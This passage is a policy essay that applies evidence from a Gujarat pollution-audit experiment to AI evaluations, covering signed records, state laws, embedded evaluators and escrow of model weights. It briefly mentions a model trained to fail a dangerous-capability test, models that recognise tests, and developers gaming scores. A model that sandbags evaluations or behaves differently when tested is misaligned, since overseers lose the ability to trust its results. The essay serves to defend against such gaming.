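No known study measures whether hashes, signatures or public logs make people more honest in AI evaluations. The recomputation experiments measured only how often a method detects a swapped model, and the partners in the double-blind pilots wanted the pilots to succeed. The closest controlled evidence comes from factories in India.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report, and a plant could lose its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit.

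However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system with four parts:

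1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

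To compare the two systems, the engineers also made unannounced visits to ordinary plants near the end of the second year.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

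False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the rules, rather than better auditors, caused the drop. But 39 percent is far above 14, so some auditors were probably still adjusting their figures.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the plants with the most to fear from an honest report improved the most. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11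 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though they did not randomize its timing.

Gujarat's old audit system is as informative for AI evaluations as the reform that changed it. The old system already had compulsory audits, standard report forms and penalties that were severe on paper. Digital signatures on those forms would have proved who submitted the invented readings, but auditors would still have invented them. The reform added a real chance that someone would repeat the measurements, and it stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors.

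Repeating a measurement is easier with an AI model than with a chimney, because an auditor can give the model the same prompt again. A second auditor can also regrade a random sample of the transcripts, and signed records prevent the first auditor from replacing those transcripts before the check.

The Gujarat experiment covered one kind of audit in one Indian state, in a market with dozens of audit firms. Only a few organisations can test the largest AI models, so randomly assigning auditors would make less difference, and auditors and developers are likely to know one another. But researchers could run a similar trial with smaller developers. Half the audits would have signed records and random rechecks, and the researchers would secretly recheck all the audits at the end. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, about 40 audits in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting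 it.

### Who could impose checks and penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

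None of the three laws appears to require hashes, signed transcripts or a public log of test runs. They mainly set the penalty in the formula, which is small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. A $1 million fine cannot deter a developer that gains more than that from a false score, even when detection is certain. Lost customers and a damaged reputation may cost a company far more, but only if the public finds out.

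Records would make these laws easier to enforce. A developer accused of a false statement about a test could blame a clerical error, but this is harder if its own server signed the wrong model name 1,000 times. Records would also help whistleblowers, because a regulator could check a leaked signed transcript from a hidden run without trusting the employee who leaked it. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many claims about AI. Insiders may also offer the best chance of exposing collusion.

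The Illinois audits could make the most difference, because they mean somebody will have a regular occasion to check. But Gujarat's plants also had a compulsory annual audit, so the results in Illinois will depend on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats part of their work. The state could follow the Gujarat design by collecting fees from developers, assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second auditor rerun a fifth of the tests.

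### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two leading developers agreed to let evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators may see things that no record of a finished test contains. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An evaluator with access to training data and internal test results is more likely to notice training towards a test or weak elicitation.

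Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

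Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

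METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in November. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

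| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and transcripts for six weeks | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months |
| What the company may keep out of reports | Any non-public information, in the October assessment | Non-public information, on request, and all results about models used only internally | Confidential information, on request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
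| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether its findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo Research also needs a formal "attestation" from OpenAI before it can publish what employees say, unless it can establish the finding independently. "Attestation" here means the company vouching for a statement, not an enclave's signed report.

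Both the access and the independence have limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the promised employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the conflicts of interest found in Gujarat, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, yet it selects its own evaluators.

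Transluce's published terms do not mention hashes or signed records, and nothing suggests that the other agreements require them. A simple commitment would be especially useful in these agreements. Before sending a draft to the company, the evaluator could salt each finding and piece of evidence separately, put them all into a Merkle tree, and publish the root. The final report would mark each redacted item with its hash. Readers could count the missing items, and anyone entitled to the full version could confirm that the evaluator had not softened its findings after the company saw them. For example, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could make this check in minutes.

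### Escrow with a scheduled reveal

Information that is too sensitive to publish this year may be harmless in three. A developer could therefore place the tested model in escrow and agree in advance when outsiders may open it:

1. On release, the developer publishes a hash of the weights and deposits an encrypted copy, along with the serving software and settings.
2. An enclave decrypts the deposit and confirms that the hash matches. Without this step, a developer could deposit random data, and nobody would notice for years.
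3. The developer splits the decryption key among five organisations, so that any three can rebuild it but no two can.
4. The key holders open the deposit after an agreed event, such as the publication of other models that exceed this one in every dangerous ability the developer tracks.
5. Anyone can then rerun the audit and compare the results with the signed transcripts.

Keeping a model in escrow can expose cheating that ordinary records miss. Outsiders could try harder to elicit dangerous abilities, compare the model's results on the original prompts and fresh ones to look for training towards the test, and examine its internals for signs that it recognises tests. An auditor who colluded with the developer would know that outsiders might later repeat the evaluation. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing it would cost less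 than $200 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month.

The threat of a penalty is weaker because the penalty is distant. If managers discount the future by 20 percent a year, a penalty of 50 in three years is equivalent to 29 today, and the chance of detection needed to deter gaming that gains them 10 rises from 20 to about 35 percent. The managers may also have changed jobs by then.

Developers' more serious objection is that the weights could still be dangerous or commercially valuable when the deposit opens. The agreed event is supposed to rule this out, but deciding whether it has happened requires further evaluations, which someone could also game. Thieves might also target the deposit. A safer version would let the key holders open it only inside a guarded enclave, where approved researchers could run tests without removing the weights. This allows less public scrutiny, but developers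 are much more likely to agree to it.

### Cost, false assurance and small firms

An auditor can hash and sign 1,000 transcripts for almost nothing, so most of the expense is labor. In Gujarat, the reformed audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, not counting repeat visits. The old price was low because auditors skipped the work, so much of the extra money paid for audits that actually took place. An AI regulator can limit the expense by checking a random sample.

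False assurance is a harder problem. Readers may take a valid signature as proof that a model is safe, when it shows only that certain weights gave certain replies. In Petrie and colleagues' open problem, for example, a model trained to fail a test of dangerous abilities would earn a low score with a perfect record. The record might make people trust the score more than they should. Some of the tools are also weaker than they look. Ansari found that commercial technology already supported fifteen of twenty methods for governing deployed AI models, but judged them ready only when the company running the model cooperates.

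The best way to limit false confidence in records is to label them narrowly. Readers can check a claim such as "The auditor fixed these prompts before the test" and are unlikely to misread it, whereas a "verified" badge may lead them to assume too much. A regulator should also treat records as an addition to other scrutiny, never as a reason to reduce it. Some risk remains, because a busy journalist or customer may still look only for the badge. But unsigned scores can also create false confidence, and they give a skeptic much less to check.

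The last objection is that formal requirements favour large firms, which can afford engineers and lawyers. This is a fair concern about enclaves and escrow, but much less so about hashes and timestamps, which free software can produce. Such records may even help small auditors, who gain more than well-known institutes from being able to prove when they wrote their prompts, because they can't rely on an established reputation. Small developers that publish their weights also have an advantage, because anyone can recompute their results. A regulator could ask every evaluator for commitments and a list of runs, and reserve the expensive tools for the largest developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold.
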